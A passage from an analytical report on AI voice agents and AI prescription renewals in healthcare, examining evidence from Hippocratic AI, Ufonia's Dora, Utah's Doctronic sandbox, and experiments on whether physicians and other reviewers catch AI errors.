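Hippocratic AI reports "zero" incidents of harm since it began. According to its press release for version 3.0, versions 1.0 and 2.0 had made more than 1.85 million patient calls. At the preprint's severe-harm rates for those two versions, that many calls would include between 1,100 and 1,850 errors serious enough to risk severe harm. Perhaps the real calls were easier, or the patients ignored the bad advice or were lucky. Or perhaps some patients were harmed and nobody traced it to a call. The company could find out by matching calls to hospital records and reviewing every patient who was admitted within a week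 of a call that raised no concern.

Hippocratic AI's *Clinical Research* wrongly describes the 307,000 calls as "real patient calls". The company's own press release calls them test calls, and *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* (Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar, 2025), an outside commentary, calls them simulated.

### Memory between calls

Polaris can keep details about a patient from one call to the next, much as a nurse who rings every month remembers that a patient lives alone or dislikes a certain inhaler. After each call, a model writes short notes about the patient, updates or deletes old ones, and discards sensitive material such as passwords and political views. The main model can use the notes on the next call.

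*Multicall Memory in an AI Care Agent for Chronic Care Management* (Sanz Ausin, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,415 calls to 4,189 patients, whose average age was 72. The company's researchers also conducted this study, which looked back at routine calls and did not randomly assign anyone. Each memory the agent used was associated with 2.47 more minutes of conversation. Patients' satisfaction was not clearly related to memory, but the study may have been too small to detect a relationship.

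The agent may have kept people talking by remembering them, or longer calls may have given it more chances to mention its notes. Sanz Ausin and colleagues acknowledge both explanations but favour the first. Among completed calls the association shrank to about half a minute, which suggests that much of the original figure came from patients who hung up before the agent could mention its notes. A longer call also isn't in itself a benefit to the patient.

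The data are also thin, with only 250 calls that used any memories. The agent can't use memories on a patient's first call, and the dataset has only 226 more calls than patients, so some of the earlier conversations must be missing from the dataset. The published estimate from the analysis of those 250 calls, 1.83 minutes, falls outside its own confidence interval of 3.14 to 5.73, so at least one of the numbers is wrong.

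The study didn't check whether the memories were accurate. If the agent mishears Ruth and notes that she has stopped her blood thinner, the mistake could affect every later call. A clinic could reduce this risk by having the agent confirm any clinical memory with the patient before relying on it.

#### How many people finish a call

Patients completed 49% of the calls in the memory study. The company's press release for Polaris 3.0 gives a completion rate of 96%. At WellSpan, the agent tried to reach 11,000 people with normal mammogram results, connected with 46% of them and finished the conversation with 25%. Part of the gap must come from what each figure leaves out, such as unanswered calls or people who hang up at once.

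The British Columbia nurses' 45% is a share of all the patients they were supposed to reach, so it is fairer to compare it with WellSpan's 25%. The lower figure doesn't show that agents are worse at follow-up calls, because someone just out of hospital has more reason to stay on the line than someone with a normal scan. The company's satisfaction score of 8.95 out of 10 needs similar caution, because in the memory study the agent itself asked for the ratings, and only at the end of completed calls.

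### Dora and cataract surgery

Dora, from the Oxford company Ufonia, does much less than Polaris, which makes it easier to test. *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* (Sevgi, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes the version used in the UK's National Health Service. Three to four weeks after routine cataract surgery, Dora asks patients about redness, pain, vision problems, flashing lights and floaters (specks that drift across their view). Fixed rules turn the answers into a "pass" or "fail", and a clinician reviews the report and decides what happens next.

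*Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care*, a 2026 review, cites a study at several centres in which Dora flagged 94% of the patients who needed attention (its sensitivity), missing the other 6%, and correctly cleared 86% of those who did not (its specificity). The review concludes that the results justify further trials but not a general end to follow-up visits.

The Dutch evaluation shows how much these figures depend on the comparison. *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* (Wanten, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), which had Ufonia staff among its authors, studied 105 patients in Maastricht. One week after surgery, patients received a call from Dora and their usual call from a clinician, who didn't know Dora's conclusion. Of the 87 patients who had both calls, Dora cleared 36 (41%) and flagged 51. The clinicians had concerns about only one of the 87,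 whom Dora had also flagged.

Sensitivity was therefore 100%, but this figure is based on one patient, and the confidence interval runs from 21% to 100%. Specificity was 42%. A clinic that used Dora this way would avoid about two in five calls, and 50 of the 51 patients it called back would be fine.

Most of those false alarms don't seem to come from Dora mishearing patients. Another clinician who listened to recordings of 100 Dora calls would have flagged 44 patients, and Dora flagged the same 44 and 12 more. So a clinician limited to Dora's questions and the patients' answers was nearly as cautious as Dora. A clinician on the call can ask a follow-up question, such as whether the eye is redder than yesterday, and be satisfied with the answer. Dora's developers could let it ask such questions too, but then it would sometimes wrongly reassure patients. Under the current rules, Dora treats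 any missing answer, and any question it can't handle, as a possible concern.

Four weeks after surgery, patients had a Dora call and an eye examination. Dora missed four of 98 who needed an unexpected change in treatment. Three had inflammation but no symptoms, so no telephone call could have found it. The fourth saw double because of a problem in the other eye.

### Missed symptoms

Two other mistakes in Maastricht are more worrying. Six patients reported new floaters in the first week, which can be a sign of a detached retina. Dora failed to register the answers of two of them and asked again, as its rules require when an answer is unclear. Both then said they had none. They may have taken the repeated question as a hint that they had got it wrong, or may not have wanted to make a fuss. Either way, repeating the question led both patients to replace a correct answer with an incorrect one.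 An agent could avoid this by escalating when a patient changes an answer.

Short answers like "no" and "a bit" are common in follow-up calls, but speech recognition often gets them wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues cite a study in which a leading commercial system got 86% of words wrong when patients spoke fewer than five words, compared with 37% in longer answers. Hippocratic AI says its own software cut errors on single words from 2.4% to 0.2%.

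Agents also have trouble judging when someone has finished speaking, and Adams and colleagues warn that agents may interrupt too early. If a patient says "I'm fine, except..." and stops for breath, the agent might cut in before the part a nurse would want to hear.

### Languages

The Maastricht study excluded people who didn't speak Dutch and those with significant hearing or cognitive problems. These patients are among the most likely to misunderstand their discharge instructions.

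Patients who rely on interpreters could benefit greatly from an agent that speaks their language. The seven Turkish speakers Sevgi and colleagues consulted in London described interpreters who arrived late, ended calls abruptly or left out clinical details. Several relied on their adult children to translate, which gave them less privacy. They would accept an agent for routine follow-up if it spoke slowly and clearly, coped with dialects and passed complex matters to a clinician.

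However, speech recognition is less reliable in many languages. Mukherjee and colleagues give the example of software mistaking the Spanish "sí" for the letter C, and report that general Arabic systems often get more than 30% of words wrong in medication names. In one of the company's cancer-screening campaigns, 18.2% of Spanish speakers agreed to a home test, compared with 7.1% of English speakers. The higher rate among Spanish speakers is encouraging, but the campaign didn't compare the agent with bilingual staff, so it can't show whether staff would have done better.

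The Dutch version of Dora translated patients' answers into English and its own replies into Dutch. Because Dora had a limited stock of sentences, a bilingual clinician could check every one. A planned trial in ten languages at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London will use a language model for the conversation, while fixed rules still decide between pass and fail. Patients will be able to speak more freely, but nobody can check in advance everything the model might say.

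### Knowing who is calling

An unknown caller who asks for a date of birth sounds like a fraudster. The Turkish speakers wanted notice of the call and a way to verify the caller. A hospital could send patients a letter or text beforehand with the date of the call and a number to ring back, which would cost little.

Patients should also know that they are talking to software and have an equivalent way to reach staff, as Rehman, Jarrett and colleagues (2026) recommend in *An Evidence-Based Framework for Patient-Facing Artificial Intelligence Integration in the Emergency Department*. Hippocratic AI says that under 3% of patients refuse to talk to its agent. In Maastricht, where researchers asked for written consent beforehand, 57 of 168 suitable patients didn't enrol. They may have objected more to the study and its paperwork than to Dora, but it's also easier to decline on paper than during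 a polite call made on their doctor's behalf.

Patients should consent separately to an agent keeping notes about them between calls. The notes can cover a patient's family, hobbies and fears, and someone who agrees to one call about blood pressure may not expect the agent to keep such details. In the memory study, participation depended on "system defaults and individual consent preferences", so some patients may never have made a choice. Sanz Ausin and colleagues analysed the records without individual consent or ethics review, which US rules allow for data stripped of identifying details.

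### Randomised trials

Very few trials have randomly assigned patients to a voice agent. *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* (Trivedi, Laranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports one in Australia, with patients who had left hospital with this heart rhythm disorder. Four patients received the calls for each one who didn't. The main outcome was a change in a quality-of-life score, and the trial also measured whether patients engaged with the calls. This is a sensible first step, but a feasibility trial isn't designed to find out whether an agent misses emergencies or keeps people out of hospital.

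A trial that could answer those questions would have to be large. Du and colleagues calculated that they needed 6,930 patients to detect a plausible fall in emergency visits. Most researchers would find a trial of that size very hard to run, but WellSpan's agent held nearly 2 million conversations in 13 months, about 5,000 a day. A hospital group of WellSpan's size could randomly assign discharged patients to a call from an agent, a call from a nurse or no call, and count emergency visits and deaths over 30 days. No such trial of a voice agent seems to have appeared. For now, the evidence for the nurses' calls in British Columbia is better than the evidence for any agent's calls, even with the flaws in how that study chose its groups.

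### Staff to answer the escalations

Escalation helps only if a member of staff responds. Rehman and colleagues recommend that each automated check-in have a named member of staff who must act on the result, and a target time for doing so. Otherwise, the agent may correctly record that a patient can't breathe, but the note may go unread over the weekend.

Hippocratic AI's agents escalated 3.4% of connected calls in June 2025 and 0.77% in August. The share of calls that needed an immediate transfer fell from 1.22% to 0.26%. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the drop to better follow-up questions, which avoid unnecessary transfers. The mix of calls may also have changed. For example, a campaign of vaccination reminders would lower the rate even if the agents had not improved.

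A low escalation rate is good only if the agent isn't missing patients who need a person. Few calls need escalating, so even an escalation error rate of 0.07% can matter. If that is a share of all calls and every error was a missed escalation, the agent missed about one in twelve of the patients who needed a person. The company's reviewers classed all of these errors as harmless. The nurses in British Columbia found something to fix in 40% of calls, but they were calling sicker patients and could fix most of the problems themselves, so their figure isn't directly comparable with the agent's escalation rate. Still, a hospital whose agent escalates under 1% of calls after discharge should check what happened to the problems that weren't escalated.

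Even rare escalations need more staff than one would expect from their number. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 connected calls over a ten-hour day and transfers 0.26% of them, or 26 patients, who each need a nurse for fifteen minutes on average. One nurse could do those six and a half hours of work within the day, but if the transfers arrive at random, about 65% of the patients would find that nurse busy. With two nurses on duty, 16% would have to wait, and with three, 3%. The nurses could do other work between transfers if they can drop it at once.

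At the June 2025 escalation rate, the same 10,000 calls would produce 122 immediate transfers and more than 30 hours of work. A hospital can't plan its staffing from the vendor's average, because a new version of the agent or a different group of patients could multiply the workload.

Agents that answer incoming calls also leave work for staff. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Call Center Operations in a High-Volume Neurology Practice* (Espinosa, Espinosa and Espinosa, 2026) reports that an agent cut a Florida clinic's backlog from over 500 messages to fewer than ten. The agent was not connected to the health records, so employees still entered appointments and processed prescriptions.

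Demand for nurses can also jump on the days when they are busiest. Hippocratic AI's agents call older people during heatwaves to check on them. An agent can make thousands of these calls in an afternoon, and if the heat is bad enough, many of the people who answer will need a nurse at the same time.

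## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In Utah, an agent built by the start-up Doctronic is allowed to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written, whereas Hippocratic AI's telephone agents can discuss a patient's medicines but not prescribe them. Under the Utah plan, physicians approve every renewal at first, later review renewals after they are issued, and finally check only a sample. This public plan for withdrawing human review is unusually detailed, but the trial appears to have spent most or all of 2026 in its first phase.

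The clinician rule in health insurance guards against wrong refusals, but with prescriptions a wrong approval can be just as dangerous. An agent might renew a blood pressure drug that a hospital told the patient to stop because of kidney damage. If it wrongly refuses to renew a blood thinner, the patient could have a stroke. Escalating the case to a physician is safer than either mistake, provided the physician responds before the pills run out.

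### What Utah agreed to

US law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. Doctronic could start only because Utah has a regulatory sandbox, in which officials temporarily suspend specific rules for a company and collect data on the results. The state legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run the sandbox. According to the launch announcement of 6 January, Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), Arizona and Texas also have AI sandboxes, and Wyoming was preparing one.

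The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic had signed the contract the previous October. It is public under the title *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), though it is no longer a draft. The agent may renew 192 listed medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days. The list ranges from vitamin E and melatonin to antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The agent may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

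In return, the state promised not to enforce its ban on unlicensed practice against the software. It also promised not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on the agent's renewals, as long as the physician has no direct contact with the patient. In the later phases, a prescription could therefore carry the name of a physician who never saw the request. Cigna's customers sued over a similar practice, alleging that doctors signed without opening the file, but in Utah Doctronic must tell pharmacists which renewals come from an AI system.

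Either side can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

### One renewal from start to finish

Suppose Dale, who is 61 and lives in Moab, takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and has no refills left. He goes to Doctronic's website, confirms that he is in Utah, enters the drug and picks a pharmacy. He then uploads his ID and a selfie, which an outside identity service checks. He also uploads a photo of his pill bottle, and the agent reads the label and compares the name on it with the name on his ID. If it can't match them, it gives Dale an email address for technical support.

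Next, the agent looks Dale up in Surescripts, a network with records of the prescriptions pharmacies have filled. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it escalates the case to a physician licensed in Utah. Otherwise it asks Dale why he takes lisinopril, whether it works, and whether he has had side effects. It also asks about his other medicines and supplements, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.

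The agent then compares his answers with clinical guidelines. If a renewal seems appropriate, the agent sends the prescription to the pharmacy, though in the first phase a physician has to approve it beforehand. It escalates cases that are complex, contradictory or worrying, but the agreement doesn't define the thresholds. Dale can ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist can send the renewal back to a physician. After a limited number of renewals, he has to see a clinician, in person or by video.

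Healthesystems gives the price of a renewal as $4, but according to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, renewals are currently free and most take a few minutes.

The identity checks are strict, but most of the medical assessment relies on Dale's own account. If he has forgotten that a doctor was worried about his last blood test, the agent may have no other way to find out.

### Three phases and no pass mark

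| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | Share of requests the AI approves, agreement with physicians, successful transmission |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases every quarter | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

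The agreement sets no minimum score for any of these measures. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter to the state's medical licensing board, Utah Department of Commerce officials added that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two begins, but they didn't define the phrase. If the physician agreement rate were 85%, officials would decide whether that was a pass or a failure only after seeing the result.

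Published accounts also differ from the agreement on the numbers. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) gives the first requirement as 250 reviews for each class of drug, but the agreement sets it at 250 patients in total. The list has nine classes, so a requirement for each class would mean 2,250 reviews. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires a review of every renewal. If 10% is right, physicians would check about 100 patients' renewals in phase two instead of 1,000. Either report may be mistaken, or the parties may have changed the terms.

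The state told the board that physicians would review phase two renewals soon after the agent issues them, but the agreement sets no deadline. In phase three, a patient could finish a 30-day supply before anyone reviewed the renewal, and it might never be reviewed. In a hypothetical month with 10,000 renewals, ten of them dangerous, a 5% sample would have a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a 10% sample would have a 65% chance.

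#### The phase in late 2026

*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. In August, seven months after the launch, the trial was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare. No announcement of phase two seems to have appeared by early December, so physicians are probably still approving every renewal.

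The original 12-month term also ended in October 2026. The agreement allows one extension of up to a year, but the state doesn't appear to have announced whether it granted one. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026), published on 9 October, still included Doctronic among the pilots it covered.

The state hasn't explained why phase one has lasted so long. Doctronic may not have reached 250 patients, or the state may have wanted more evidence before moving to the next phase. If fewer than 250 people used the service in seven months, it gained fewer than 36 patients a month. At that pace, another 1,000 patients would take more than two years, longer than the agreement can last even with its extension.

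### What the 91% and the 97% measure

In May the state published a data sheet covering what Fierce Healthcare describes as the trial's first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. News reports have put physicians' agreement with its recommendations at both 91% and 97%, and both figures are correct.

A physician reviewed each recommendation and agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. The 97% is the share of cases in which at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The second physician must therefore have agreed with the agent in about two-thirds of that 9%.

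The Marginal Revolution blog post *Doc in a Box* (2026) reproduces some of the data sheet's information on escalated cases. Doctronic arranged telehealth appointments for these patients. The physician agreed that a renewal needed more information in 69% of reviews and considered the agent too cautious in 31%.

Out of 1,000 requests, these percentages work out as follows:

| Agent's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
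|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | First physician agreed | 655 |
| | First physician wanted more information, second agreed with the agent | 43 |
| | Both wanted more information | 22 |
| Escalate (280) | Escalation was right | 193 |
| | Escalation was too cautious | 87 |

The 91% is the better measure of how the agent compares with an ordinary physician. Doctronic asked for a second opinion only when the first physician objected, so the 97% includes every renewal that either physician approved. A second physician reviewing the 655 undisputed renewals would probably have questioned some of those too. The share that *both* physicians would have approved is therefore at most 91%, and likely lower.

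If the software had simply recommended every request, the first physician would have agreed with 742 of the 1,000, or 74%. This assumes that a physician who called an escalation too cautious would have approved the renewal. The agent's 91% agreement rate therefore shows that its screening does separate easier cases from harder ones, but some of that agreement arises because most renewals are unproblematic.

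The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the agent had collected. If the agent failed to ask Dale about a recent hospital stay, the physician wouldn't know about it either and might agree with a dangerous renewal. Agreement with physicians can't reveal this kind of error. Finding it would require comparing a sample of the agent's conversations with the patients' full medical records.

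In *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the licensing board, Utah officials wrote that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The published percentages can't confirm this, because the second opinions they cover all come from disputed cases, in which physicians disagree more than usual.

### What 250 patients could establish

The published results don't include the number of cases, but Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If the agent had made 180 recommendations (72% of 250 requests), the 95% confidence interval around the 91% would run from about 86% to 94%.

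About three months into the trial, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page on the trial, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Among the cases in which its system and physicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the worst as carrying a "minor-to-moderate" risk.

If none of 250 patients suffered serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three, or 1,200 people if 100,000 used the service. If none of the 1,250 patients in phases one and two did, the upper limit would fall to 0.24%, about one patient in 400.

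Even this is too generous to the agent, because a physician approves everything in phase one. A clean record would show that the agent is fairly safe with a physician, but the decision at the end of the phase is whether it needs one. The most useful number for that decision is how many of the agent's recommendations would have seriously harmed someone if nobody had stopped them.

The total also combines drugs with different risks. A wrongly renewed vitamin will harm few people. Only five of the 192 drugs are in the list's class for preventing blood clots. If ten of the 250 patients took one of those five and none were harmed, the true rate of harm for those drugs could still be as high as 26%. The version described in Medical Economics, with 250 reviews per class, would be a much better test.

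Changes to the software would weaken the evidence further. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, since physicians found many escalations overcautious. That would spare patients some unnecessary appointments, but the newly approved cases would be ones the old version escalated, so the results from the first 250 patients wouldn't apply to them.

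Doctronic's proposal to the state also cites a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The study is limited evidence about renewals, because treating a new problem such as a sore throat has little in common with deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

The state has started an independent evaluation of the data, but no results seem to be public yet. A separate outside test found weaknesses when users tried to trick the system. The AI office concluded that existing safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances.

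### The licensing board's call for suspension

In a letter on 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the programme immediately, pending further discussion. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it: eight physicians and three physician assistants. They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision about the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

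They also objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. According to Perrone, the board's head said its members found out from the news. In its proposal, Doctronic had promised to share its results with the state medical board and presented the trial as a chance for the board to learn.

The state refused the next day. It said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the board's role is advisory. Its main reason was that a physician reviews every refill in phase one, so the programme already met the normal standard of care.

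That is a good argument against an emergency suspension in April, but it doesn't support phases two and three, which remove the safeguard the state relied on. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected in May to a design in which human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The American College of Physicians also opposes letting AI approve renewals unless a physician reviews them at the time.

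Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, takes a more favourable view in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). She considers the safeguards meaningful, including the review of the first 250 patients. Utah lists her as an adviser on AI in healthcare.

The dispute has since eased. The AI office has set up a joint working group with the board and asked its members to help evaluate the results.

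### Access to medicines and missing records

Utah's case for the trial is that many people run out of medicine because they can't easily reach a prescriber. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written two weeks after the exchange with the board, cites an estimate that 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider. New patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment, especially in rural areas.

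The memorandum also cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans a year die because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. An agent can prevent only some of these deaths. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to "friction", but that includes people who can't afford the drug. Other patients forget or stop because of side effects. In an update at about three months, the state acknowledged that it didn't yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

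How much the agent helps will depend on who uses it. If Dale has no doctor, he may have to choose between an imperfect renewal and no lisinopril at all. But an online renewal may also replace an appointment with a doctor he already has, who would have noticed that his kidneys were getting worse.

The agent's main handicap in these decisions is that Surescripts shows little beyond which prescriptions a patient has filled. A full medical record would also contain test results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and notes from hospital stays. If a hospital had told Dale to stop taking lisinopril, the prescription could still look active in the pharmacy data.

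The AI office replies that ordinary renewals are often based on limited information too. A covering physician may work through a queue of requests with little time for each, and Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills without the prescriber's approval. But the office concedes that this comparison is incomplete, because a patient's history matters most in long-term illness.

Utah considered requiring patients to share their records, but this would have excluded many of the people the trial is supposed to help. It chose instead to have Doctronic recommend that patients share their records or book a free telehealth visit, and to log why any patients refuse.

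#### Riskier drugs

The memorandum supports the lighter option partly on the grounds that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes metformin and several statins. The memorandum mentions both among the drugs for which test results are relevant.

The office also proposed new rules for particular drugs. It wanted to remove flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, or the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, the agent would have to ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned procedures, and any "yes" would go to a physician. Patients would also need recent laboratory results on file, a physician visit after about 90 days and then a review twice a year. For the diuretic chlorthalidone, the office proposed a blood test within 30 days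 of the first refill.

These precautions are sensible, and ordinary code could enforce most of them. But the proposal doesn't name diuretics such as furosemide, or ticagrelor, another antiplatelet drug on the original list. The state later told the board it had removed one drug, presumably flecainide, and clarified the process for others.

### The FDA, liability and insurance

Utah can suspend only its own rules, and the agreement leaves federal law in force. The main federal question is whether the agent is a medical device, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would regulate. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, said in MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that renewing prescriptions may instead count as practising medicine, which is normally a matter for the states. The agency hasn't ruled on Doctronic. It has signalled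 that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but it could change its position.

The agreement also preserves injured patients' right to sue. The waiver protects physicians only from enforcement by the state, and Doctronic must cover the state's costs if the trial leads to claims.

Doctronic's terms of service were much less favourable to patients. The version the AI office reviewed in May included a statement that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the trial, because Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgement. The state has since told the board that the terms now clarify liability.

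Doctronic has what it calls a first-of-its-kind malpractice insurance policy for AI. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Mello says courts haven't yet worked out whether the company bears the responsibility that a prescribing doctor normally would. A patient harmed in phase one could also argue that the physician who approved the renewal was responsible, but in phase three there may be no such physician.

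### New pilots

Utah has expanded the programme without waiting for Doctronic's trial to finish. In October 2026 it added three pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that all three could eventually run without human review. The state has also asked the licensing board to help assess about 40 more proposals.

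The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, goes beyond renewals to initial prescriptions. When Doctronic's agent considers renewing Dale's lisinopril, a clinician has already decided that the drug suits him, and he has taken it for some time. Nolla's agent has no such earlier decision or history to rely on. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), Nolla's plan also has three stages of physician review.

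Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that Utah launched the new pilots with outside evaluators. Outside evaluation could correct a weakness of Doctronic's first results, for which the company's own physicians graded its agent.

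## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch errors

The clinician rule in US health insurance and the first phase of Utah's prescription trial both rely on human reviewers to notice most wrong recommendations. The 91% agreement rate in Utah doesn't show whether physicians notice them, because nobody knows how many of the renewals they approved were mistakes. Researchers can test whether reviewers catch errors by showing them a known number of wrong recommendations.

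### When review reduces errors

Suppose an agent decides 10,000 claims and gets 5% of them wrong, and a person then reviews every decision. If the reviewers catch 40% of the 500 errors, 300 remain. But reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly change 1% of the 9,500 correct decisions, they add 95 errors, which makes 395 in total, or 3.95%. In general:

remaining error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

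Here *e* is the agent's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that reviewers catch and correct, and *f* is the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly change. If *c* falls to 10%, the remaining error rate is 5.45%, so the insurer would make fewer errors without review.

Review reduces the number of errors only if *c* is greater than *f*(1 − *e*)/*e*. This minimum rises quickly as the agent improves:

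| Agent's error rate | Minimum *c* if *f* is 1% | Minimum *c* if *f* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 19% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 99% | 9.9% |
| 0.5% | impossible | 19.9% |

As an agent becomes more accurate, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions they could wrongly overturn. A firm can partly avoid this problem by sending reviewers only the cases the agent is most likely to get wrong, which is the aim of exception handling. The formula also gives all errors equal weight. A reviewer who stops one dangerous prescription and wrongly blocks five vitamin refills has increased the number of errors but probably done more good than harm.

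### Physicians given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's answers critically, so they should have been fairly good at spotting an AI's errors. In the summer of 2025 they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians got the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

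Other physicians scored the quality of the reasoning without knowing which group it came from. The average score was 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Participants' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the group given flawed advice got about 62% of the other three right, which means the errors misled them in nearly three out of ten of those cases.

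The trial had no group without AI, so it measures the effect of wrong advice but not whether ChatGPT helped or harmed overall. The physicians had more than twelve minutes per case, and half of the advice was wrong, which may have made them suspicious. A reviewer who has seen an agent get hundreds of cases right has less reason to be suspicious.

An earlier experiment with mammograms suggests that people check an AI system's suggestions less carefully after it has been reliable. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how 27 radiologists saw suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The experiment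 had no group that saw errors from the start, so it can't show how much of the drop came from the ten correct suggestions.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, provide enough detail to estimate both *c* and *f*. They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw the answer and sources from CORA, an AI assistant, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

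The published counts imply the following results for the 736 final answers:

| CORA's answer | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right (644) | 577 | 67 |
| Wrong (92) | 31 | 61 |

So *c* was about 34% and *f* about 10%. CORA alone was wrong 12.5% of the time, but the physicians who used it were wrong 17.4% of the time, so they would have done better by copying every answer. Too much trust in CORA explains only part of their errors, because in 61 of the 67 cases in the top row, the physician had started with a wrong answer and didn't adopt CORA's correct one.

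That isn't a good argument for removing the physicians, because the questions came from public exam-style collections that may have been in the model's training data. On case reports too recent to have been in that data, a version of CORA built on the same family of models got only 62% right, although those questions were also harder because they required written answers. Physicians would have many more errors to catch if CORA performed that badly with real patients.

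*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that supports referrals to specialists. The researchers couldn't distinguish the notes of physicians who had PreA's help from the notes of those who didn't. This is some evidence that physicians don't simply copy an AI's output in ordinary practice, although the notes would also look alike if physicians had ignored the chatbot. The researchers didn't insert errors to test whether physicians would catch them.

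### Grades and court judgments

No published experiment seems to have tested how well claims handlers review an AI agent's decisions. The nearest substitutes are experiments on reviewing school grades and court paperwork, because reviewers there also compare documents with set criteria.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise graded 5 out of 10. The exercise had two versions, and the grade was wrong in both. A list marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so teachers could easily work out that the fair grade was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers told teachers, at random, either that a colleague had given the grade or that an AI system had, and asked what grade the work deserved.

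When teachers saw a grade that was too harsh, their own grades ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had given the harsh one, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment, the difference was 0.3 points, or 22%. When the grade they saw was too lenient, it made no clear difference whether they thought it came from a colleague or an AI.

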